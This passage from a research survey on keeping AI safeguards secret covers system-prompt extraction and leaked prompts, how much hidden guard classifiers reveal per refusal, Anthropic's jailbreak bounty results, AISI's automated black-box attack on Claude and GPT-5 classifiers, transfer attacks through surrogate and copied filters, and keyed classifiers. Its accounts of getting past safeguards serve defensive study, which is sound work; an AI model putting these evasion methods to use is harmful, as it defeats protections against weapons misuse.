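The researchers compared AdvGuard with other defenses on four openly available models, using two automated attacks that revise their queries after each response. The table shows the lowest and highest results across these tests.

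| Defense | Prompts copied exactly | Similarity in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73–95% | 0.81–0.99 |
| Protective instructions around the user's message | 22–93% | 0.64–0.99 |
| Output filter | 0–19% | 0.33–0.63 |
| Prompt obfuscation (replaces the prompt with a version that is harder to extract) | 0–4% | 0.09–0.30 |
| PromptKeeper (regenerates suspicious answers using a dummy prompt) | 0–1% | 0.01–0.22 |
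| AdvGuard | 0–1% | 0.02–0.25 |

PromptKeeper did about as well as AdvGuard, but it has to examine the model's answers, while AdvGuard needs only the user's queries. AdvGuard wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of ordinary queries.

The second and third stages start only when a group contains at least 30 queries. Most successful extractions in the two studies above took far fewer, so the first stage would usually have to stop them on its own. When Nayan and colleagues tested that stage by itself, it caught at least 95% of attack queries in one set of tests but only 69% when they mixed the attacks with ordinary conversations. They excluded attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, and neither of the two attacks was designed to evade AdvGuard.

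### What an attacker gains

A leaked password or access key does the most direct damage, because a thief can use it immediately. A password can pass the three tests of a key, but not if it is in text that users can extract. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes security guidance for software developers, therefore advises keeping credentials out of prompts. In *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, OWASP also tells developers not to treat the prompt as a secret or a security control.

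According to *LLM07:2025 システムプロンプトの漏洩 (System Prompt Leakage)*, a Japanese translation of the same entry, the real risk comes from storing sensitive data in the wrong place or relying on the model to decide what each user may do, not from the disclosure itself. The entry adds that attackers can work out many of a system's guardrails just by using it.

Developers seem to follow the advice on credentials, at least in the prompts that have become public. Patsakis and colleagues ran an automatic scanner over their 407 files, and it flagged four for possible secrets. They inspected the four by hand and found only instructions about handling credentials.

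Most leaked text is business logic, meaning instructions that make the product work. Patsakis and colleagues sorted the text with a simple classifier and assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures, 12% to formatting and style, and about 5% to safety policy. The classifier was right on 35 of 48 test passages, so these shares are rough. A competitor could save work by copying such instructions. The instructions could also help an attacker misuse the product's tools by showing which tools exist and when the model may use them.

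The safety rules are the part of a hidden system prompt that matters most for jailbreaks. Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers can use these rules to plan an attack. For example, if the prompt allows detailed answers in an educational setting, attackers know to present their requests as educational. This is plausible, and even one sentence from a long prompt could help them. But Zheng and colleagues did not measure whether the prompts they recovered made jailbreaks more successful. To test that, researchers could give the prompt to one group of attackers but not another, then compare the groups' success rates on the same forbidden requests with the same number of queries.

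Reading a hidden system prompt probably helps an attacker only modestly. Refusal training and guard classifiers still apply, whatever the prompt permits. An attacker who hasn't seen the prompt can find an exception for educational requests by trying one. In the competition that Nasr and colleagues organized, participants broke defenses without knowing whether any were present. Knowing the rules may still save time, especially when each failed attempt could get the attacker's account closed.

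### Publishing prompts, and the case for hiding them

Anthropic began publishing its chatbot's system prompts in August 2024. Willison (2024), in *Anthropic Release Notes*, welcomed this as an extension of the company's earlier transparency. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*, Alex Albert, then Anthropic's head of developer relations, said the company would keep publishing them but gave no reason. For current models, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

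Patsakis and colleagues compared five system prompts that Anthropic published for Claude with versions that appear to have leaked. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words, about 35% of them on safety policy. The leaked ones averaged 20,215 words, about 9% of them on safety policy, and most of the extra text concerned tools. If the leaked copies are accurate, Anthropic has published much of the safety guidance in its prompts and withheld mainly the instructions for running the product.

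xAI has put Grok's prompt on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Google and OpenAI reveal the prompts of at least the two coding tools mentioned above, since the tools' source code is public.

Hiding a prompt may still slow down a competitor, and it denies casual attackers a ready-made description of the rules. An attacker who finds a leaked copy cannot be sure that it is complete or current. Patsakis and colleagues found that more than ten times as many words changed between successive versions in one series of leaked Claude prompts as between Anthropic's official versions, which suggests that much of the variation came from the leaks themselves. But an attacker who doubts a rule can test it on the chatbot. A developer can also plant a dummy prompt to detect extraction attempts, though this is meant to catch the attacker, not to protect the real instructions.

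Secrecy also keeps users from reading the rules that shape the answers they get, and a detector that blocks extraction attempts will also block some honest questions. In the 407 prompts, Patsakis and colleagues counted 76 emphatic instructions about protecting the prompt or the system, and 56 about harmful content. The larger danger is that a developer relies on a hidden rule to prevent serious harm. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues recommend enforcing such rules outside the model, for example by screening its output and requiring fixed software checks before it can take consequential actions. Those safeguards can keep working after the prompt leaks.

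## Hidden classifiers: how much each answer reveals

A guard classifier's secrets do not appear in the text that the main model reads, so a user cannot get the model to repeat them. The company that runs the classifier can hide its weights, blocking threshold, training examples, and written policy on what to block. An attacker with black-box access may know none of these, but he learns whether the system blocked each query he sends.

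A bare answer or refusal does not show an attacker how close the classifier's score came to its threshold. How much protection comes from hiding the classifier therefore depends on how much an attacker can learn from a great many of these replies.

### What Anthropic published and what it kept secret

Anthropic has published much of the design of the classifiers that guard its Claude models against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, January 2025) described the first version. The name comes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden subjects. In the paper's example, the list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training writes examples of both kinds. The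 researchers then translate them, reword them and disguise them in the style of known jailbreaks.

Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once this estimate exceeds the threshold.

The paper's appendices contain the full constitutions and the templates that present text to the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues left out some details "to preserve system security", and the trained weights stayed secret. Anyone who reads the paper knows what the classifiers should block and how Anthropic trained them, and could train a similar classifier to practice attacks on, but cannot calculate the score that the real one would give a query.

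Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, described a successor in January 2026. The earlier output classifier had scored answers without the questions, so it missed some answers whose meaning depended on the question. The new system scores each answer together with the conversation that led to it, and does so in two stages. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's internal numbers, checks every exchange at almost no extra cost. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate classifier scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

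*z* = 0.55*a* + 0.45*b*

Here *a* is the probe's score and *b* is the classifier's. Cunningham and colleagues published even the weighting of the two scores, but an attacker who knows the formula still cannot work out *a* or *b* for his own query, because that requires the main model's internal numbers and the classifier's weights. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% of it to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

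### The information in a yes or no

Shannon's theory provides a measure of how much an attacker learns from one reply. Let *p* be the probability that a query passes, as far as the attacker can judge before he sends it. The average information in the reply, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

If half of the attacker's queries pass, *p* is 0.5 and each of the two terms is 0.5, so a reply carries 1 bit, the most a yes or no can carry on average. If only one query in a thousand passes, the first term is 0.001 × 9.97, or about 0.0100, and the second is 0.999 × 0.00144, or about 0.0014. A reply then carries about 0.011 bits on average, and the attacker needs roughly 88 such queries to learn as much as from one query with even odds. Most of this information comes from the rare query that passes, which gives him about 10 bits. A blocked query gives him only 0.0014 bits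 because he already expected the block.

*Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) gives the condition for using the formula this way. The information in a reply equals its entropy *H* when the hidden facts fully determine the reply, as they do for a fixed classifier with a fixed threshold. If the system adds randomness, some of the entropy is noise, and the attacker learns less than *H*.

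At the flag rate Cunningham and colleagues measured, an honest user learns only roughly 0.006 bits about such a filter from an ordinary query, because the user can be almost certain that it will pass.

A visible score would reveal much more. A score reported to two decimal places could take about a hundred values and carry up to 6.6 bits. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker needs 1,000 bits of information about a classifier to find a jailbreak. He would need at least 151 queries if he saw scores, and 1,000 if he saw only whether each query passed and half of them did. If only one query in a thousand passed, he would need about 88,000. Hiding the scores and blocking nearly everything he tries would therefore multiply his work by almost 600. That is a real obstacle to someone typing queries by hand, but adding about nine bits to a cipher's key would multiply an attacker's work by about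 as much.

A hidden classifier's replies reveal nothing only if the attacker can predict all of them. A classifier that blocked everything would reveal nothing, but nobody could use the model behind it. Any useful classifier has to let some queries through, and what an attacker learns from the replies adds up.

A real system may also reveal more than a yes or no. When an output classifier cuts off an answer partway through, the attacker can see where. In a thousand-token answer, the position of the cut could reveal up to about 10 bits of information. Anthropic accepts this leak because users want to read an answer as the model writes it.

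### The attacker as a learner

The calculation above treats one query at a time. In the same paper, published in August 2026, Dutta and colleagues also modeled an attacker who learns over a series of queries. Most of the paper concerns AI systems that ask users clarifying questions, and an appendix applies the same mathematics to someone probing a defense.

Their attacker starts with beliefs about features of the defense that he cannot see, such as which filters fail under stress. After each reply, he revises these beliefs by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. He chooses his next query partly for its chance of working at once and partly for what he expects to learn from it. Let Δ*I*ₜ be the amount by which reply *t* changes his beliefs, and *n*ₜ the number of tokens he spent on that query. The leakage rate per thousand tokens is

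*R* = 1000 · Σ Δ*I*ₜ / Σ *n*ₜ

If each query uses 200 tokens, the leakage rate is 5 bits per thousand tokens for an attacker who learns 1 bit from every reply, and about 0.06 for one who learns 0.0114 bits.

The formula suggests two ways to protect a hidden classifier. The first is to make refusals uninformative. If the system draws the wording of every refusal from one fixed set, regardless of why it refused, the attacker learns nothing from the wording. The attacker still learns that the system refused, and the reply's length and delay may reveal more. The second way is to limit how many tokens anyone can send. If a company can keep *R* below some ceiling, a cap on tokens also caps the total an attacker can learn.

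Dutta and colleagues admit that these quantities are difficult to estimate in real systems, and that the modeler chooses which hidden features to list. Their experiments covered guessing games and the choice of prompts, not attacks on safeguards. Limiting how much information an attacker gains also does not cap the harm, because nobody knows how few bits a jailbreak requires, and an attacker whose first guess works has learned almost nothing beforehand. The model is useful mainly for its focus on the rate of learning, which a company can reduce even if it cannot prevent learning altogether.

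### Thousands of hours of human attacks

The best evidence that a hidden classifier can withstand attack comes from two contests that Anthropic ran. In the first, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025), the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. Nobody got more than six answers with about as much detail as an unguarded model gives. However, the classifier was a prototype that refused too many harmless queries to be practical.

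One report in that contest looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but it turned out to result from a programming error in the software around the output classifier. The classifier worked, but the error let participants read up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

Anthropic then opened a system to the public from February 3 to 10, 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants held more than 300,000 chats and spent about 3,700 hours. For five days nobody got through all eight questions, but four participants did on the last two days. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal. It called another borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of an answer and rework the jailbreak for some questions. The other two did not qualify as universal.

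Two days into the test, Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. It paid both prizes and gave extra awards to the other two successful participants, for a total of $55,000.

Anthropic released the paper along with the public test, so participants could read about the design but did not have the weights. This makes the test a fair trial of a published design with secret weights. Because no comparison group received the weights, the test cannot show how much of the resistance came from secrecy and how much from the quality of the classifiers.

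In some ways, participants had it easier than a criminal would. An automated grader told them whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, while a criminal would have to test the instructions in practice. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them as it saw attacks succeed. But participants averaged only about 11 hours and 900 chats each, so the test provides little evidence about someone who can send hundreds of thousands of automated queries.

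For the successor, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs by having paid testers attack each one. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Queries by testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million queries | Added computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
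| Earlier design, separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100 |
| One classifier that scores answers in context | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the last system and found no universal jailbreak. The reduction in computation is very large, but the gain in robustness is less certain because the jailbreak counts are so small. If the last system were no better than the first, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and testers would still find one or none about 12% of the time. Cunningham and colleagues also note that experts outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for the system with two classifiers in stages, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

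### The UK AI Security Institute's attack

On February 17, 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated attack on both Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani et al., 2026) reports attacks on the classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late November 2025 and the input classifier that guarded GPT-5 earlier that month. For each query, the attack program received only whether the classifier had flagged the exchange, with no access to scores, weights or explanations.

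They scored the answers with a rubric that checks for specific technical details. Before the attack, the average score was 0% for both systems. The table shows the scores after the attack, on questions about biological misuse that the program had not used to develop it.

| Target | Queries | Cost | Average score | Best score within 50 queries per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | 25.5% | 39.9% |
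| Anthropic's classifiers, with basic follow-up prompting | 660,000 | $330 | 68% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | 75.6% | 94.3% |

The query counts and costs are for developing the attack. The averages include only replies that contained some text, and they are lower if blocked attempts and refusals count as zero. Davies and colleagues used a different set of questions for each company, so the two companies' results are not directly comparable. According to AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bug bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak, and knew of no earlier fully automated black-box attack that had succeeded against these classifiers. OpenAI confirmed that this was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written jailbreaks. The abstract of *Boundary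 Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, in its version for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, repeats the claim about Anthropic's classifiers but no longer mentions GPT-5.

If each reply reveals at most 1 bit, 660,000 replies reveal at most 660,000 bits, or about 80 kilobytes. Even a small language model with a billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, holds about 24,000 times as much. The attackers therefore cannot have reconstructed the classifier from its replies, but they found inputs that got through even though the weights stayed secret.

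Each query against Anthropic's classifiers cost about a twentieth of a cent, but developing the method took months of research. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with the institute's help, because the published account omits some details. Davies and colleagues note that Anthropic designed its classifiers to resist less skilled people with less time and fewer queries.

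The attack also defeated only the classifiers. Davies and colleagues used a separate jailbreak, which people had found by hand, to overcome the main model's refusal training, a step they consider much easier. More importantly, they worked from accounts that the companies had exempted from bans. Most of the queries needed to develop such an attack are individually harmless to the company, but together they produce a great many flags, which would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. The study therefore shows that bare yes-or-no replies contain enough information to break these classifiers, but not that an outsider could collect that many replies.

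### What the companies changed, and a test in May 2026

AISI reported its results to both companies at least six weeks before publication. It states that both have reproduced the attack and developed measures against it, but gives no details of OpenAI's. Anthropic shared three preliminary findings, which Davies and colleagues include in their paper:

- Classifiers based on probes may be harder to attack in this way than classifiers that read text.
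- Training a classifier on successful attacks may help it detect new ones of the same kind.
- Choosing at random between two similarly trained classifiers for each query may be more robust than using either one, even if the attack works on each separately.

Anthropic gave no figures for any of these. The third would make the replies noisier, so by Dutta and colleagues' reasoning, an attacker should learn less from each one. Davies and colleagues did not test their attack on classifiers with much randomness.

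Getting past a strong classifier often requires disguising the request elaborately, and a model that has to work through the disguise may answer less well. Researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". Defenders could also hope that the loss was large, so that an attacker who got past a hidden classifier would receive poor advice.

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss for Anthropic. They tested five Claude models under 28 jailbreaks, using multiple-choice questions, mostly in biology, as a stand-in for harmful tasks. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length. Newer models are better at decoding disguised questions, so the same disguise reduces their accuracy less.

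AISI's attack caused one of the smallest losses in model accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ran it against Anthropic's deployed classifiers and obtained 135 attack texts from a single run. With these texts, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy. They then used the attack on 25 harmful biology prompts with three models and scored the exchanges with the latest classifier in use, which missed 92% to 100% of them. Each model lost less than 5% of its accuracy. The next best attack evaded the classifier up to 84% of the time and reduced the models' accuracy by 10% to 14%. Some complex ciphers also evaded it often, but they reduced accuracy by about a third.

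If Anthropic's classifier already included any of the three measures, they did not stop the attack in this test. Zhu and colleagues advise that when companies argue a model is safe to release, they should not rely on jailbreaks making it much less capable.

The evasion rates are rough because each of the 25 prompts accounts for four percentage points. They also count every exchange the classifier let through, whether or not the model gave a harmful answer. Multiple-choice questions may understate the loss on longer work. In a preliminary trial on a multi-step task, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues scored each exchange separately, so they did not test batch-level monitoring, which AISI recommends as the main defense against its attack.

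## Transfer attacks: preparing on a system the attacker controls

An attacker who probes a hidden classifier has to send queries to the company that runs it, and the company can log them. A transfer attack avoids most of this exposure because the attacker develops it on a surrogate, such as a model he has downloaded, and contacts the real target only when the attack is ready. *NeuroStrike* (2025), which describes a program that learns on an open model to write jailbreaks, counts this as an advantage because the provider is less likely to detect work done offline.

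Transfer also lets attackers get around the limit on how much each reply reveals. Forty yes-or-no replies reveal at most 40 bits, but an attacker who starts with a nearly finished attack may not need more. Hiding a classifier's weights therefore does little to prevent attacks on weaknesses it shares with systems outsiders can study.

### Why attacks carry over

Companies train their language models on overlapping text and teach them to refuse many of the same requests. Some start from the same published model. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that networks with similar training respond similarly to the same inputs, even if they work differently inside.

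They prove this for a simple case. Let *φ*(*x*) be the list of numbers that represents an input *x* inside a network, and let *w* be the weights that turn this list into an output:

*f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*)

Suppose a second network computes the same *f* but represents every input in different coordinates, with output weights that compensate exactly. An attack that changes the input *x* works equally well on both networks, but one that changes the internal numbers directly usually fails on the second, because the same change points in an unrelated direction there. If the new coordinates are a random rotation and the list of internal numbers has 4,096 entries, the effect shrinks to about 1% of its original size on average, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

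Users of a chatbot can attack it only through their input, and this is the kind of attack that transfers. Gupta and colleagues developed jailbreak texts on pairs of surrogate models from a set of 16 and tested each text on the other 14. The success rate of a single text could range from 0% to 100% across these targets, and it seemed higher on targets built on the same language model as the surrogates.

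In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) used 10,329 jailbreak prompts to measure how transfer between 20 open models relates to the models' similarity. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 others with the closest internal representations in each model. They rated two models as more similar when more of these neighbors matched. Jailbreaks also transferred between some dissimilar models, but transfer between highly similar models was never weak.

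An attacker can also make his surrogate more similar to the target by training it on the target's answers. Angell and colleagues did this with three pairs of open models, using answers to 52,000 harmless requests. In one pair, the overlap rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks developed on the surrogate worked better on the target after the training. The attacker sends the target only harmless requests during this stage, so a guard classifier has nothing to flag, though the number of requests might attract attention.

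### From image classifiers to GPT-5

Researchers had known since 2014 that attacks transfer between image classifiers. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that attacks can also transfer between language models. They used the gradients of open models to find suffixes, short nonsensical strings added to a request, and some of these also worked on closed chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, 2025) linked this transfer to the direction in a model's internal numbers that is associated with refusal. Success on other models correlated strongly with how far a suffix pushed the model away from that direction, and only weakly with how similar two requests were in meaning.

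Early transfer rates could be very high. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (2024) reports that an attack transferred from GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on all 50 harmful requests tested on Claude 3 Sonnet. Suffixes have since become much less transferable. In *TAO-Attack* (2026), a suffix developed on a small open model had an 82% success rate on the old GPT-3.5 Turbo, but a low one on GPT-4 Turbo and two of Google's Gemini models. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports a similar pattern for prompt injection. Suffixes developed on a small Qwen model worked roughly 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

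Attacks that work through meaning seem to transfer better than nonsense strings. The best method in *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) succeeded on 46.67% of requests to GPT-4.1 and 18.67% to GPT-5, where every earlier method tested scored zero. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took the 40 most harmful simulated conversations found on gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and replayed them unchanged on newer closed models. Seven (17.5%) worked on Claude Opus 4.7 and six on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only three of the seven and two of the six got the most harmful kind of answer. Success rates this low can still matter, because an attacker can prepare many attempts offline and may need only one to work.

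### STACK

McKenzie and colleagues, from AISI and the research organization FAR.AI, tested transfer attacks against a whole layered defense. They protected the open model Qwen3-14B with smaller open models as input and output classifiers. They tried several standard attacks that took no account of the layers. The strongest rewords each request up to 40 times using persuasion techniques.

On requests about causing harm with weapons, this attack succeeded 99% of the time without classifiers. It succeeded 84% of the time against Llama Guard 4, a guard model from Meta, and 13% against Google's ShieldGemma. The rate fell to 0% when the researchers used Gemma 2, a general-purpose model with 9 billion weights, as the classifier and gave it instructions and two worked examples. On a broader set of harmful requests, the same defense let 12% through.

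The paper's own attack, STACK, targets each layer separately. It rewords the request to get an answer from the main model, searches for text that gets many different requests past the input classifier, and then does the same for the output classifier. This attack reached the 71% success rate reported earlier. The search cost about $1,000 in computing time.

In the transfer version, the attacker no longer sees which layer blocked a query. McKenzie and colleagues built a surrogate defense from a different model, Qwen3, with a much simpler instruction and no examples. They could see the surrogate's scores, and used it to develop the classifier part of the attack for about $30 of computing time. When they used it on the original defense, 33% of the forbidden requests succeeded. Each request took at most 40 queries to the original defense, whereas AISI needed 660,000 queries to develop one reusable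 attack by probing Anthropic's classifiers directly.

The figure of 40 does not include the queries this attacker would need to choose the best candidates. To save time, the researchers chose theirs by testing them on the target's separate layers, which the attacker could not do. They expect that he could test combinations on the whole defense instead, but they did not measure how many queries that would take. Their output classifier also scored only complete answers. They could not transfer an attack that works on a classifier that scores the answer as the model writes it, as Anthropic's does.

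The defender benefited from the 15% refusal rate on harmless queries, but the models were small, which helped the attacker. The result shows that transfer attacks can defeat a layered defense whose design and weights the attacker never sees, but it is weak evidence about how often they would succeed against a large commercial system.

McKenzie and colleagues recommend four changes:

- Make all refusals look alike, for example by having the main model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request.
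- Run each query through every layer even after one has flagged it, so that the delay does not reveal which layer did so.
- Control access to the classifiers tightly, and do not offer them or close relatives of them as open models or separate moderation services.
- Train the classifiers on private data, or build them from an unpublished model, so that they differ from anything an attacker can download.

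Uniform refusals and delays would not stop the transfer attack, which already assumes that the attacker cannot tell the layers apart. To defend against it, defenders have to limit access to similar systems or make their own defense different from them, which McKenzie and colleagues consider harder to achieve.

### Guard models that anyone can download

Attackers have a growing choice of surrogates because several companies publish guard models for other developers to use. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, the French company Mistral has released a guard model with only 3 billion weights that scored 84.9% on a set of text benchmarks. The score combines the share of harmful texts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B scored the same, Qwen3Guard-8B 84.0%, Nemotron-3.5-Safety-4B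 83.3% and Llama Guard 4 69.1%.

Anyone who downloads such a model can see its scores and test it as often as they like. Shieldstral also lets its operator describe in plain language the rule it should apply, without retraining. An attacker could use this to imitate a company's policy, such as the lists of permitted and forbidden subjects that Anthropic has published for its first classifiers. But a surrogate with the same rules or the same benchmark score may not make the same mistakes. Two filters that each miss 10% of harmful texts may miss entirely different ones, and an attack transfers only if both filters miss it.

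If a company puts an open guard model into its product unchanged, an attacker who identifies the model has white-box access to that layer. Smaller companies may still be better off with a filter that attackers can study than with none. A company that can afford its own classifier could start from an open one and train it further on private data.

### Copying a hidden filter

An attacker can also build a surrogate from the target's own behavior. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, tried this on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. Their surrogate, an open model with 8 billion weights, answered a set of prompts and learned from the scores the commercial system gave its answers. The researchers then picked the prompts on which the surrogate differed most from the commercial system and generated variations of them for the next round. They estimated the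 cost at less than $85 in fees.

They report that the surrogates matched the originals' rules at a rate above 0.92, but this figure comes from a multiple-choice questionnaire about philosophical and ethical values. It does not measure how often the surrogate would block the same requests. Their other results suggest a looser match. Llama Guard rated the toxicity of answers to jailbreak prompts (lower is better), and ChatGPT averaged 0.025 while its surrogate averaged 0.201. The best of the older copying methods scored 0.254.

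The surrogates also distinguished malicious prompts from harmless ones with 84% to 90% accuracy, so they were fair filters, but they could have reached this accuracy without copying the originals' errors. Yao and colleagues saw only each system's outputs, so they could not separate the effects of its guard classifier from those of the main model's refusal training. They also did not measure whether jailbreaks developed on the surrogates worked on the commercial systems.

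*Jailbreak Connectivity* (2026) uses copies more narrowly, to prepare jailbreak images for models that accept pictures. For each target, one predictor estimates whether the model will answer and another estimates whether the jailbreak will succeed. The attack program then searches for images that should pass on several models at once. A surrogate used this way only has to be right often enough about the attacks being considered, even if it differs from the target elsewhere.

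### The record against the strongest classifiers

In February 2026, Davies and colleagues knew of no transfer attack that had produced a universal jailbreak for biological misuse against Anthropic's classifiers or GPT-5's input classifier. They add that transfer alone is generally weaker than attacks that use the target's replies. Even with image classifiers, transfer often fails to make the target output a particular wrong label.

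This record counts in favor of hidden classifiers, but most of the automated attacks that Davies and colleagues surveyed had never targeted classifiers. Attackers had also found universal jailbreaks by other means. In a separate test, McKenzie and colleagues developed one for Claude Opus 4, partly by hand and partly by automated search on the live system, with Anthropic's permission. It worked on 79 of 100 harmful questions about biological weapons. They also attacked OpenAI's GPT-5, and both companies have since fixed some of the weaknesses the team found.

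The automated search on Opus 4 failed at first because the classifier blocked every attempt, leaving the program nothing to learn from. It worked once the researchers found a starting point that sometimes got through. A transfer attack might supply such a starting point even if it rarely succeeds on its own. By the formula in the previous section, a reply carries about 0.47 bits of information if one query in ten passes, 41 times as much as if one in a thousand passes. A company that tests transfer and direct probing separately could therefore underestimate an attacker who combines them.

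### Detectors that outsiders cannot copy

Private training is the simplest way to make a classifier differ from the available surrogates. *Snare* (2026) offers some support, finding that suffixes developed on three public base models almost never worked on versions with a small amount of additional training, and vice versa. But this training was designed to interfere with the search for suffixes, so ordinary training on private data may protect less. The study by Angell and colleagues is another reason for caution, because an imitator can pick up some of a model's weaknesses from its harmless answers. A classifier that returns only a yes or no gives an imitator much less to learn from, and Angell and colleagues recommend adding separate classifiers to a model's own refusal training.

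A detector can also read the main model's internal numbers, as the probe in Anthropic's newer system does. Outsiders cannot run this probe, but they can build a similar one. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that for many open models, including Llama, Gemma and gpt-oss, a simple formula applied to the model's internal numbers can separate harmful from harmless exchanges.

Attacks on such probes may still transfer despite Gupta and colleagues' proof. The attacks that failed in their experiments changed the internal numbers directly, whereas a chatbot's user sends text. If two probes react to text in the same way, the same text will fool both, however differently the models represent it. The private numbers therefore protect the probe only to the extent that they make it respond to text differently. Researchers could measure this by developing attacks against probes on several open models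 and trying them on a probe in a closed one. Anthropic's preliminary finding that probes may be harder to attack concerned direct probing, so it does not show whether they are also harder to attack by transfer.

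## Secrets that can be replaced: keys, randomness and rotation

Private training makes a detector harder to copy, but the training data makes a poor key. Several researchers have tried to give machine learning defenses a better key, a random secret that can differ between products and change after a leak. Most of this work concerns image classifiers. All of it faces the difficulty that a classifier has to apply its key to every input, including the attacker's, whereas the intended reader of a secret message supplies the key himself.

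### Keys for image classifiers

In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks*, Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy (2018) proposed a classifier whose design is public except for a key. The key determines a fixed rearrangement of pixels, which the system applies to every image during training and before classification. An attacker may know the architecture and the training data and see the final labels, but he must not see the scrambled image, because he could easily work out the key from it.

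The test images had 28 × 28 pixels, so there are 784! possible keys, each a different arrangement of the pixels. This is equivalent to a key of about 6,400 bits, which is too long to guess. Replacing the key is difficult because each key needs its own trained classifier. Taran and colleagues suggest that every self-driving car could have a different key, but admit that this makes training more complex.

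Scrambling single pixels also destroys the shapes in a picture. AprilPyone and Kiya (2020) report in *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* that this scrambling loses a lot of accuracy on larger and more varied image collections. They instead divided each image into small blocks and used the key to alter pixels only within each block. Their best version labeled 92.30% of ordinary test images correctly and 91.48% after a strong gradient attack. An unprotected classifier scored 95.45% without any attack.

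Their attacker had the classifier's weights and knew the algorithm, but had to prepare images with a guessed or estimated key. Someone who queries the finished system doesn't need the key, because the system applies it to every image. A good cipher can withstand such queries because a small change to its input changes the output unpredictably, but a classifier has to give similar images similar labels, so an attacker can alter an image little by little until the label changes. *Ensemble of Models Trained by Key-based Transformed Images for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020), which builds on the block method, acknowledges that black-box attacks can work without the key and proposes a group of classifiers that vote.

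In *The Taboo Trap*, Shumailov, Mullins and colleagues (2019) used limits on a classifier's internal responses as the key. They measured how strongly its units respond to ordinary images, chose limits for these responses, and retrained the classifier to stay within them. An image that pushes any response over its limit sets off an alarm. A manufacturer could choose different limits for its consumer and industrial products. Shumailov and colleagues expected an attack developed on one product to fail on the other, but they report no test of this.

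Shumailov and colleagues tried three sets of limits on a classifier of handwritten digits. The alarm caught 94% to 98% of images from a simple one-step attack, and 61% to 94% from an attack that repeats the gradient step. It caught only 1% to 12% of images from DeepFool, a stronger attack that searches for a very small change. They acknowledge that attacks which refine an image over many steps can break the defense. They designed it to protect inexpensive devices from attacks that need little computation, and it adds almost no computation once the classifier is in use.

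In *A cryptographic approach to black box adversarial machine learning*, Shi, Hsu and Bishop (2019) spread the secret over many classifiers. Suppose a system trains 100 classifiers to recognize ten kinds of object. For each classifier, it divides the ten kinds into two groups at random, and the classifier learns only which group an image belongs to. Each kind of object then has its own pattern of 100 yes-or-no answers. The system gives a new image the label whose pattern best fits the classifiers' answers, or no label if even the best fit has too many mismatches.

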